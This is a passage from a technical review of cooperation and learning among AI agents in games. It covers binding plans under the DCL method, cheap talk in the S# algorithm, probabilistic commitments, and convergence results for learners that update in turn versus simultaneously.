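At first, player 1 gains by lowering p, its probability of proposing C, so it learns to propose defection. Once both players accept (C, C) and reject plans that would give them less than −2, player 1's expected payoff becomes −2 + pr, where r is player 2's probability of proposing C. Player 1 then gains by proposing C more often, as long as player 2 sometimes proposes it too.

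### The incentive constraint

Zhu and colleagues add a constraint to guide the proposals early in learning. On average, the proposed plans should be worth at least as much to every agent as play without an agreement:

E[Qᵢ(m)] ≥ E[Qᵢ(a)] for every agent i,

where m is a proposed plan and a is a joint action drawn from the fallback policies. If the plans fall short for any agent, every agent's proposal policy receives a penalty in proportion to the shortfall. The agents can always satisfy the constraint by proposing what they would have played anyway.

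In the prisoner's dilemma, the constraint requires 2r − p and 2p − r to be at least zero. If player 2 proposes C 80 per cent of the time and player 1 only 10 per cent, the plans give player 2 an average payoff of −2.6, 0.6 less than mutual defection. The penalty then pushes player 1 to propose C more often and player 2 less often. The constraint discourages such one-sided plans but allows mutual defection, which satisfies both conditions.

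The penalty also provides feedback when agents rarely agree. If ten agents each accept half the time, all ten accept only about once in a thousand rounds. Agents then learn little from binding plans, but they can still use their value estimates to judge plans that nobody carried out.

The constraint makes each agent's proposals depend partly on the other agents' losses. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does not sacrifice self-interest, because every agent can still reject a plan. But an agent that cared only about its own return would have no reason to include the penalty in its learning rule, so the designer has to impose it.

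### Results in three conflicts

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with three other approaches, averaging each learning curve over 10 random seeds. In IPPO, agents learn independently in the original game. In mediated learning, agents can hand their decisions to a mediator that tries to maximise the agents' total return. In MOCA, agents can agree to contracts that transfer rewards between them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, and to defect if they did not agree. The decentralised version reached the same result but fluctuated more, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to poor early estimates of the other agent's policies. Agents with an unconstrained mediator came second. IPPO and MOCA settled on mutual defection within a few iterations.

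The grid game extends the conflict over 16 steps. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells. For each cell an agent advances towards the other's starting point, it gains 1 point per step and the other agent loses 2 points. If both stay at their own ends, each gets 0, and if both cross the row, each gets −3 per step. DCL agents gradually learned to stay, while agents using the other methods did not.

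In the repeated conflict game, agreeing on one step at a time cannot help.

| Conflict game | Player 2: A₁ | Player 2: A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A₁** | 0 and 0 | −1 and 2 |
| **Player 1: A₂** | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

A₂ is better for each player whatever the other does, so without an agreement both play it and get 0. Any plan for a single step that gives one player 2 gives the other −1, and that player should reject it. But if the players take turns accepting −1, each averages 0.5 per step. Zhu and colleagues therefore let agents propose actions for several steps at once, and the agents learned to alternate. The plan has to bind for more than one step because otherwise a player that has just received 2 would refuse to take its turn at −1. In Game 4, self-interested agents could alternate without such a plan because each outcome in their cycle was itself an equilibrium.

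Longer plans allow more compromises but are harder to learn. With two actions, an agent has 4 possible proposals for two steps and 65,536 for sixteen.

### Larger groups and free riders

Zhu and colleagues also tested DCL with the incentive constraint in a public goods game with up to 10 agents, using five random seeds. Agents can contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares equally. The printed formula omits the division by the number of agents, but without that division every agent would gain by contributing and there would be no conflict. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the game's payoffs, assuming each agent contributes either 0 or 1.

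| Agents | Plans accepted (per cent) | Total payoff | Highest possible total | Contributors implied by the total | Fewest contributors without a loss to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.997 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.4 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 99.1 | 3.659 | 5 | 7.3 | 7 |

Agreement stayed above 99 per cent, but the total payoff fell from nearly 100 per cent of the maximum with two agents to 73 per cent with ten. Free riding probably explains the drop. If four of five agents contribute, each contributor gains 0.2 and should accept the plan, although the fifth agent gains 1.2 without contributing. If a second agent stopped contributing, the other three would each lose 0.1 and should reject the plan. In the larger groups, the number of contributors is close to the minimum that contributors should accept. An acceptance rule prevents plans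 that make someone worse off, but it doesn't ensure that the agents share the gains fairly or contribute as much as they could.

Training also took longer in larger groups, rising from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten.

### What "faster convergence" rests on

Zhu and colleagues report that DCL converges faster, but they base this on the shape of the learning curves and do not report how many iterations each method needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, IPPO and MOCA settled sooner than DCL, but at a worse outcome. DCL reached high payoffs that the other methods did not reach within 10,000 iterations, which is different from reaching the same payoffs faster.

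The IPPO agents also had no opportunity to propose or accept plans, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game they played. A fairer test would give independent learners the same three stages. If they learned to cooperate as quickly as DCL agents, the rules of the game would explain the speed, rather than the gradients through the other agents' decisions. The settings also differed, since Zhu and colleagues list an exploration bonus for DCL and mediated agents but none for IPPO or MOCA. They acknowledge that DCL uses experience inefficiently because it learns only from games played with its latest policies.

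DCL agents can propose only specific actions, and Zhu and colleagues leave random policies to future work. An agent therefore cannot propose to choose between two actions by a fair coin toss, which is player 2's best commitment as leader in Game 2. Alternating between the two actions over several steps can give the same average payoff, but the other agents then know each move in advance.

### Announcements that do not bind

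Agents can also announce plans that they remain free to abandon. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games with Cheap Talk* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) defines cheap talk as costless, non-binding and unverifiable communication. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate should change nothing, because defecting gives a higher payoff whether or not the other player believes the promise. If the players meet again, they can punish a broken promise in later rounds.

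Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, used this possibility in a learning algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp"). Before play begins, S# uses the game's payoffs to compute a set of strategies. Many of these aim at a particular compromise, such as cooperating in every round or taking turns at the higher payoff. S# then repeats the following steps:

1. It keeps the strategies that could earn at least its aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently considers achievable.
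2. If its partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only strategies that fit the proposal. If none of the acceptable strategies fits, it ignores the proposal.
3. It selects one of the remaining strategies, follows it for several rounds and sends messages that match it, such as a proposed plan or a threat.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards the average payoff it received.

Some of the strategies enforce the plans they propose. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, players might each get 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A partner that defects once gains 2 points over cooperating. S# then defects until the partner's total since the deviation is lower than it would have been under the plan. After one round of punishment, the partner has 6 points, the same as if it had cooperated twice. After a second,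 it has at most 7 instead of 9, so S# stops defecting and announces that it forgives the partner.

S# also guards against false promises by listening less often to a partner that fails to carry out its own proposals. If a partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals, S# stops sending messages. Both players send messages at the same time, so their plans can conflict, but they have many rounds to resolve the conflict.

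### The effect of talking on cooperation

In the final and most complete of three user studies, Crandall and colleagues paired 66 people with each other and with S# in three repeated games. In some games the players could send messages from a fixed list, and in others they could not send messages. The researchers counted a round as mutual cooperation if the players chose the outcome, or took their turn in the cycle of outcomes, that maximised the product of their gains over what each could guarantee alone.

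Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Without messages, pairs of S# agents cooperated about as often as pairs that included people did with messages. When the S# agents could also exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than either of these groups. Without messages, S# is identical to an earlier algorithm, S++, so the comparison changes only the communication. This isolates the effect of messages better than Röpke and colleagues' experiments, where agents with messages also took more learning steps.

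Messages also helped both people and S# start cooperating in fewer rounds, although Crandall and colleagues plot the difference without stating its size. They counted the rounds before a pair cooperated twice in a row, using 50 trials per game for pairs of machines and 36 pairings for each combination that involved people. Even S++ was fast compared with many other learning algorithms, which need thousands of rounds to start cooperating, if they ever do. S++ computes its strategies before the first round and only has to learn which one to use, whereas Röpke and colleagues' agents also have to learn the payoffs.

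One of the games, the Alternator Game, resembles the repeated conflict game that DCL agents solved with binding plans. With Oudah and colleagues' payoffs, players who alternate between 100 and 40 average 70 each. A player due to receive 40 could get 70 by breaking the agreement, which would reduce its partner's payoff from 100 to 35. Although the agreement isn't binding, a player has a reason to keep it if it expects to be punished for breaking it or wants its own turn at 100.

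The same approach worked in a game with several moves per round. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking blocks until each has a set of three. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that a fair but inefficient division gives each player 18 points per round. If the players instead alternate who gets the best set, each earns 40 points in one round and 10 in the next, an average of 25. An early version of S# that sent messages but did not respond to them earned much more with human partners when it was allowed to send messages.

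Messages worked best when the sender did what it said it would do. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed, because it derived its messages from the strategy it intended to follow. Many people broke their promises or stopped cooperating after it had been going well, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had been as honest and loyal as S#, they would have cooperated with each other nearly as often as pairs of S# agents did. This estimate assumes that their behavior would not otherwise have changed.

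### Promises with a deadline and a probability

An agent may fail to keep a promise because of events outside its control. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) therefore defines a commitment by a time T and a probability p. The agent making the promise, the provider, must follow a policy that brings about a certain condition by time T with probability at least p. The other agent, the recipient, plans as if the condition will come about at exactly time T with probability exactly p. An earlier or more certain promise is generally better for the recipient but restricts the provider more. To find a good compromise, the provider offers a short list of commitments and states what each is worth to it. The recipient adds its own values and picks the commitment with the highest total. Suppose one promise is worth 6 to the provider and 7 to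 the recipient, and a looser one is worth 9 and 3. The recipient picks the stricter promise because its total is 13, compared with 12 for the looser one. The method assumes that both agents want to maximise their joint reward. A self-interested provider could exaggerate the value of the promise it preferred.

### Who enforces a commitment

In DCL, the game carries out every plan that all agents accept, so no agent can break one. The leader-follower protocols also require leaders to play what they announced. Real agents need another means of enforcement, such as a system that controls their actions or a penalty for breaking the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, a player that breaks an agreement to cooperate gets 0 instead of −1, so any penalty greater than 1 would deter it. Someone has to detect the violation and impose the penalty. S# does this without an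 outside authority, but only because it meets its partner repeatedly and can see what the partner played.

Promises to succeed with a given probability are harder to enforce in this way, because a single failure does not prove that the provider broke its promise. A provider that promises success with probability 0.9 but follows a policy that succeeds with probability 0.7 has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least nine times in ten attempts. The recipient would need many observations, or access to the provider's policy, to tell whether the provider had kept its promise.

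## What is proved about learners that update in turn

Two agents can also take turns without committing to anything. In alternating updates, one agent updates its policy, the other sees the new policy and updates in response, and so on. With simultaneous updates, both agents respond at once to each other's previous policies. Theorems about alternating updates bound how many rounds the agents need, whereas the convergence theorem for Hi-C covers only what the leader converges to.

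Agents that use policy communication only partly update in turn. They swap roles every round, so the updates they make when they receive a message alternate. But in Röpke and colleagues' protocol, both agents also update simultaneously after each payoff, when the leader's information is a round old.

### Two numbers that chase each other

A small game shows why the order of updates matters. One player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first pays the second xy. The first player therefore moves x down the slope of xy, and the second moves y up it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

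With simultaneous steps of size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so every step takes the players further away. With alternating steps, x moves first, to x′ = x − ηy, and y then responds to the new value, moving to y′ = y + ηx′. Now the quantity x² + y² − ηxy never changes, because it equals x′² + y² + ηx′y both before and after the two moves. The second player's step works out as ηx − η²y, and the extra −η²y pulls y inwards just enough to cancel the outward drift.

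If the players start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1, they are about 145 from the equilibrium after 1,000 simultaneous steps. With alternating steps, their distance stays between 0.98 and 1.03, and they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps without reaching it.

The average position of learners that update in turn does approach the equilibrium. Each change in x is −η times the current y, so the average of y over T steps is the total change in x divided by −ηT. Since x stays bounded, this average shrinks like 1/T, and after 1,000 steps it is at most 0.02. When the learners update simultaneously, their average position is about 1.4 from the equilibrium, which is further than their starting point.

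Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that this behaviour occurs generally in zero-sum games of this type, where one player's gain is the other's loss and strategies can be any numbers. They illustrate it with 125 alternating steps from (35, 35) at η = 0.5. The same number of simultaneous steps of that size would multiply the distance by more than a million.

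The full policy protocol lacks this stability. The table shows the protocol's pattern of updates in the same game, assuming that both players know the payoffs exactly.

| Order of updates | Updates per player in 1,000 rounds | Distance from equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, η = 0.1 | 1,000 | 145 |
| Simultaneous, η = 0.15 | 1,000 | about 68,000 |
| Alternating, η = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.98 to 1.03 |
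| Policy protocol, all updates, η = 0.1 | 1,500 | more than 1,000,000 |
| Policy protocol, only updates on receiving a message, η = 0.1 | 500 | 0.98 to 1.03 |

The protocol's extra updates account for only part of the growth, because it also does worse than simultaneous learners whose steps are 1.5 times as large. The rest comes from the updates after each payoff, which rely on old policies. Dropping these updates would make the protocol stable in this game, but would remove two-thirds of its learning steps. Probabilities cannot grow without bound as x and y do, so in a game such as matching pennies the agents would instead swing between always playing one action and always playing the other.

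### Regret and alternating regret

The theorems measure learning by regret, which compares a learner's total loss with that of the best single policy in hindsight. Let f_t(x) be the loss from playing policy x against the opponent's policy in round t. If the learner plays x_t in round t, its regret after T rounds is

Σ f_t(x_t) − minₓ Σ f_t(x).

For example, suppose action A loses 0, 1 and 0 in three rounds, action B loses 1, 0 and 1, and the learner always mixes them evenly. The learner loses 1.5 in total and would have lost 1 by always playing A, so the regret is 0.5.

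In a zero-sum game with simultaneous updates, the sum of the two players' regrets, divided by the number of rounds T, equals the duality gap of their averaged policies. This gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. So if regret grows more slowly than T, the averaged policies approach equilibrium.

Alternating updates break this link. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, explain that the first player compares x_t with its alternatives when the opponent plays y_t, while the second player, still holding y_{t−1}, compares y_{t−1} with its alternatives when the opponent plays x_t. The payoffs in the two regrets come from different pairs of policies, so they no longer cancel.

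Alternating regret repairs this by counting both encounters. Each policy meets the opponent's policy that it responded to and then the one that responds to it:

Σ [f_{t−1}(x_t) + f_t(x_t)] − minₓ Σ [f_{t−1}(x) + f_t(x)], with f₀ = 0.

The two players' alternating regrets add up to 2T times the duality gap, apart from a term that never exceeds the range of the payoffs.

### How fast the gap closes

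Many of the results concern Hedge, a learning rule that adds up each action's past losses and plays action i with probability proportional to exp(−η · total lossᵢ). Hedge is a special case of mirror descent, a family of gradient methods that keep policies within their permitted range.

Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, proved that taking turns improves the rate from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). Taking turns also allows larger steps. According to *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent* (2024), the classical rate uses steps of order T^(−1/2) and the improved rate uses steps of order T^(−1/3), which are about 0.001 and 0.01 for a million rounds.

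In *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (August 2026), Tao and Zheng reached (log d)/T, where d is the number of actions, with a modified rule called alternation-aware Hedge. They first obtained the proofs with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Method in zero-sum games | Updates | Gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.001, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
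| Standard Hedge | Simultaneous | T^(−1/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Standard Hedge, 2022 bound | Alternating | T^(−2/3) | 32,000 |
| Optimistic learners | Simultaneous | 1/T | 1,000 |
| Alternation-aware Hedge | Alternating | (log d)/T | 1,000 · log d |

The constants are small enough for the difference to matter in practice. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Tao and Zheng's bound on alternating regret gives a gap of at most (8 ln d + 1)/T. With two actions and 5,000 rounds, the length of Röpke and colleagues' runs, that bound is about 0.0013, compared with about 0.033 for the textbook bound for simultaneous Hedge.

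Nguyen and colleagues cite later work that improves on the 2022 bound for unmodified methods, reaching T^(−4/5) for alternating mirror descent under certain regularity assumptions and 1/T for an alternating gradient method. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (2026) goes further, showing that standard alternating mirror descent achieves a rate like Tao and Zheng's. A result by Hait and colleagues, cited by Tao and Zheng, shows that the alternating regret of ordinary Hedge can grow as fast as T^(1/3), but it allows an arbitrary opponent, and two players who both follow the same rule may do better.

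### Why it helps to know half of the loss

In each round of alternating regret, the learner faces the sum of two losses, one of which it already knows. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses 1 and which gains 1. Under ordinary regret, no learner can expect to do better than break even. But after 10,000 rounds, the luckier action has typically gained about 80, so the regret is about 80. This gain grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, so no learner can guarantee ordinary regret that grows more slowly than √T.

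Alternating regret counts each loss twice, so the luckier action's lead becomes 160. But the learner can now put 51 per cent of its weight on the action that has just gained. It then gains 0.02 per round on the known loss, or 200 in total, and still averages zero on the unknown loss, so it finishes about 40 ahead of the best fixed action.

A cleverer opponent could cancel these gains by reversing the previous loss every time. But then neither action would build up a lead over the other, so the learner would have no regret.

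Alternation-aware Hedge implements this idea. It starts with weights much like those of Hedge and calculates θ, the weighted average of the actions' latest losses. It then multiplies each action's weight by 1 − (c − θ)/2, where c is that action's latest loss. If two actions have equal weights and their latest losses are 0.5 and −0.5, the learner plays them with probabilities of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

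The proof uses a potential, a number that starts at log d. The alternating regret against any action is at most eight times this potential. Tao and Zheng show that the potential's change in each round is a concave function of the unknown loss. This function has a maximum of zero, reached when the new loss exactly reverses the old one, measured relative to the averages. The potential therefore never rises, whatever the opponent does, and alternating regret never exceeds 8 log d. In the usual proof for Hedge, by contrast, every round adds a small error, and these errors add up to √T.

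No rule can do much better. Tao and Zheng describe an opponent that forces an alternating regret of about 2 log d on any learner.

### Games without opposite interests

In most of the earlier examples, the agents' interests conflict only partly. For such general-sum games, Tao and Zheng prove that two learners that update in turn approach a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of (log d)/T. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of policies from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single policy of its own. The rates for earlier methods had an additional factor that grew with log T.

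Neither learner has to know the other's payoffs, so agents can keep their utility functions private. The result also covers continuous choices, such as the quantities in the Cournot game, if each player's payoff is concave in its own choice. The rate is then of order (log T)/T for a fixed number of dimensions.

However, a coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker outcome than a Nash equilibrium. It describes the record of play, not the policies that the agents end up with. In the restaurant game, spending half the evenings together at each restaurant is a coarse correlated equilibrium that gives each person an average payoff of 1.5. Each person's average policy is then to choose each restaurant half the time. If both followed this policy independently, they would meet only half the time and average 0.75 each.

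### When the order decides whether agents converge

Updating in turn can improve the rate of convergence, and it can also determine whether learners converge at all. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game in which the same learners, starting from the same policies, converge if they take turns updating but never converge if they update together.

The learners use regret matching. For each action, a learner keeps a running total of regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the learner did. It resets negative totals to zero and plays each action in proportion to its total. Predictive versions add the latest regret a second time as a forecast of the next one, though Nguyen and colleagues add only half of it.

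The game is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses to the other three, by 4 to rock and by 3 to paper and scissors. If both players start by playing all four actions equally often, the unequal losses give rock a small advantage. After one simultaneous update, both play rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each, and they never use the fourth action again. The duality gap is then only 0.2. But as the players keep updating simultaneously, they circle the equilibrium at a distance, and the gap eventually stays at or above about 0.58. If they update in turn, the policies themselves, not just their averages, converge to playing rock, paper and scissors equally often.

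Simultaneous and alternating learners also behave differently when they use momentum. A learner with momentum adds β times its previous step to the current one, so a negative β undoes part of the previous step. In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025) modelled both kinds of learner with differential equations that closely follow small discrete steps. In games of the xy type, simultaneous learners diverge whatever the value of β, while alternating learners converge exponentially if β is negative and the steps are small enough. Gidel and colleagues had proved the same for the discrete steps in 2019.

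For the xy game, Feng and colleagues' equations imply that each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by roughly

1 + η²(1 + β)/[2(1 − β)³] with simultaneous updates and 1 + η²β/(1 − β)³ with alternating ones.

The simultaneous factor exceeds 1 for every β between −1 and 1. The alternating factor is 1 without momentum, which causes the endless circling, and is below 1 when β is negative. With η = 0.1 and β = −0.5, 1,000 alternating steps shrink the distance to roughly a quarter of its initial value, while 1,000 simultaneous steps double it.

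### When alternation is unnecessary or harmful

Learners that update simultaneously can be just as fast in zero-sum games. Optimistic learners use the latest loss as a forecast of the next one, and according to *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, work from 2015 already implied a rate of 1/T for them. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, studied a form of regret matching in which the overall size of the accumulated regrets never shrinks. It reaches a rate of 1/T and its policies approach the set of Nash equilibria whether the learners update simultaneously or in turn. A good forecast can therefore make up for outdated information, as taking turns can.

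Alternation does not work for every method, and whether it works can depend on a detail of the learning rule. Alternating regret matching with the full forecast performs well in practice, but nobody has proved that it converges in general. Nguyen and colleagues also tried forecasts of less than one half in three games that they chose for the purpose. The alternating learners were still oscillating after a billion rounds, and the gap of their averaged policies shrank only at about T^(−1/2). With a forecast of exactly one half, the gap shrank at 1/T in the same games.

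Taking turns may be a drawback for agents that share all their payoffs. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, analysed how finite gradient steps deviate from the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow. If two players minimise the same loss with simultaneous updates and equal learning rates, this deviation moves them towards flatter regions, which tends to stabilise learning. If they alternate, part of the effect changes sign for the player that moves second and pushes it towards regions where the loss is steep in the other player's parameters. In zero-sum games, however, alternation weakens a destabilising effect.

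Rosca and colleagues tested the prediction for shared losses by splitting an image classifier into two parts and training them as two players. Alternating updates led to steeper loss slopes and less stable training than simultaneous updates. This is a single test on a neural network, and the drawback may not matter in games with small payoff tables, but it shows that results from zero-sum games need not hold for teams.

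### How well the theorems fit the benchmark games

The regret theorems assume full feedback, meaning that after each round a learner knows how each of its policies would have done against the opponent's actual policy. Policy messages nearly provide this once an agent has learned its joint-action value table, while announced actions provide less information.

Hedge's learning rule fits the agents of Röpke and colleagues less well. Both use a softmax policy, but Hedge adjusts each action's score by its full payoff, however rarely the learner plays it. The slope in the agents' actor-critic method contains the factor π(aᵢ), so the score of an action that an agent plays 1 per cent of the time changes very slowly. A proof for Hedge does not apply to such a learner, even in an ordinary zero-sum game.

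The most serious mismatch is that the theorems require each player's utility to be linear or concave in its own policy, whereas Player 1's utility is convex in all five games. With linear or concave utility, a mixture of policies gives at least the average of their utilities. Without this property, the inference from low regret to equilibrium fails. It must fail in Games 1 and 2, which have no Nash equilibrium.

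Game 2 is also unstable for a different reason than the xy game. Its players' utilities are 8 + 2d² and 4 − d², where d is the imbalance between the two objectives. If both players start close to an even mixture, player 1's slope moves d away from zero twice as strongly as player 2's slope moves it back. With small steps, the imbalance therefore grows whether the players update together or in turn. The proved rates cannot explain why utilities in Game 2 stayed closer to their final levels when the agents announced their policies, or why learning curves rose faster in the games with equilibria.
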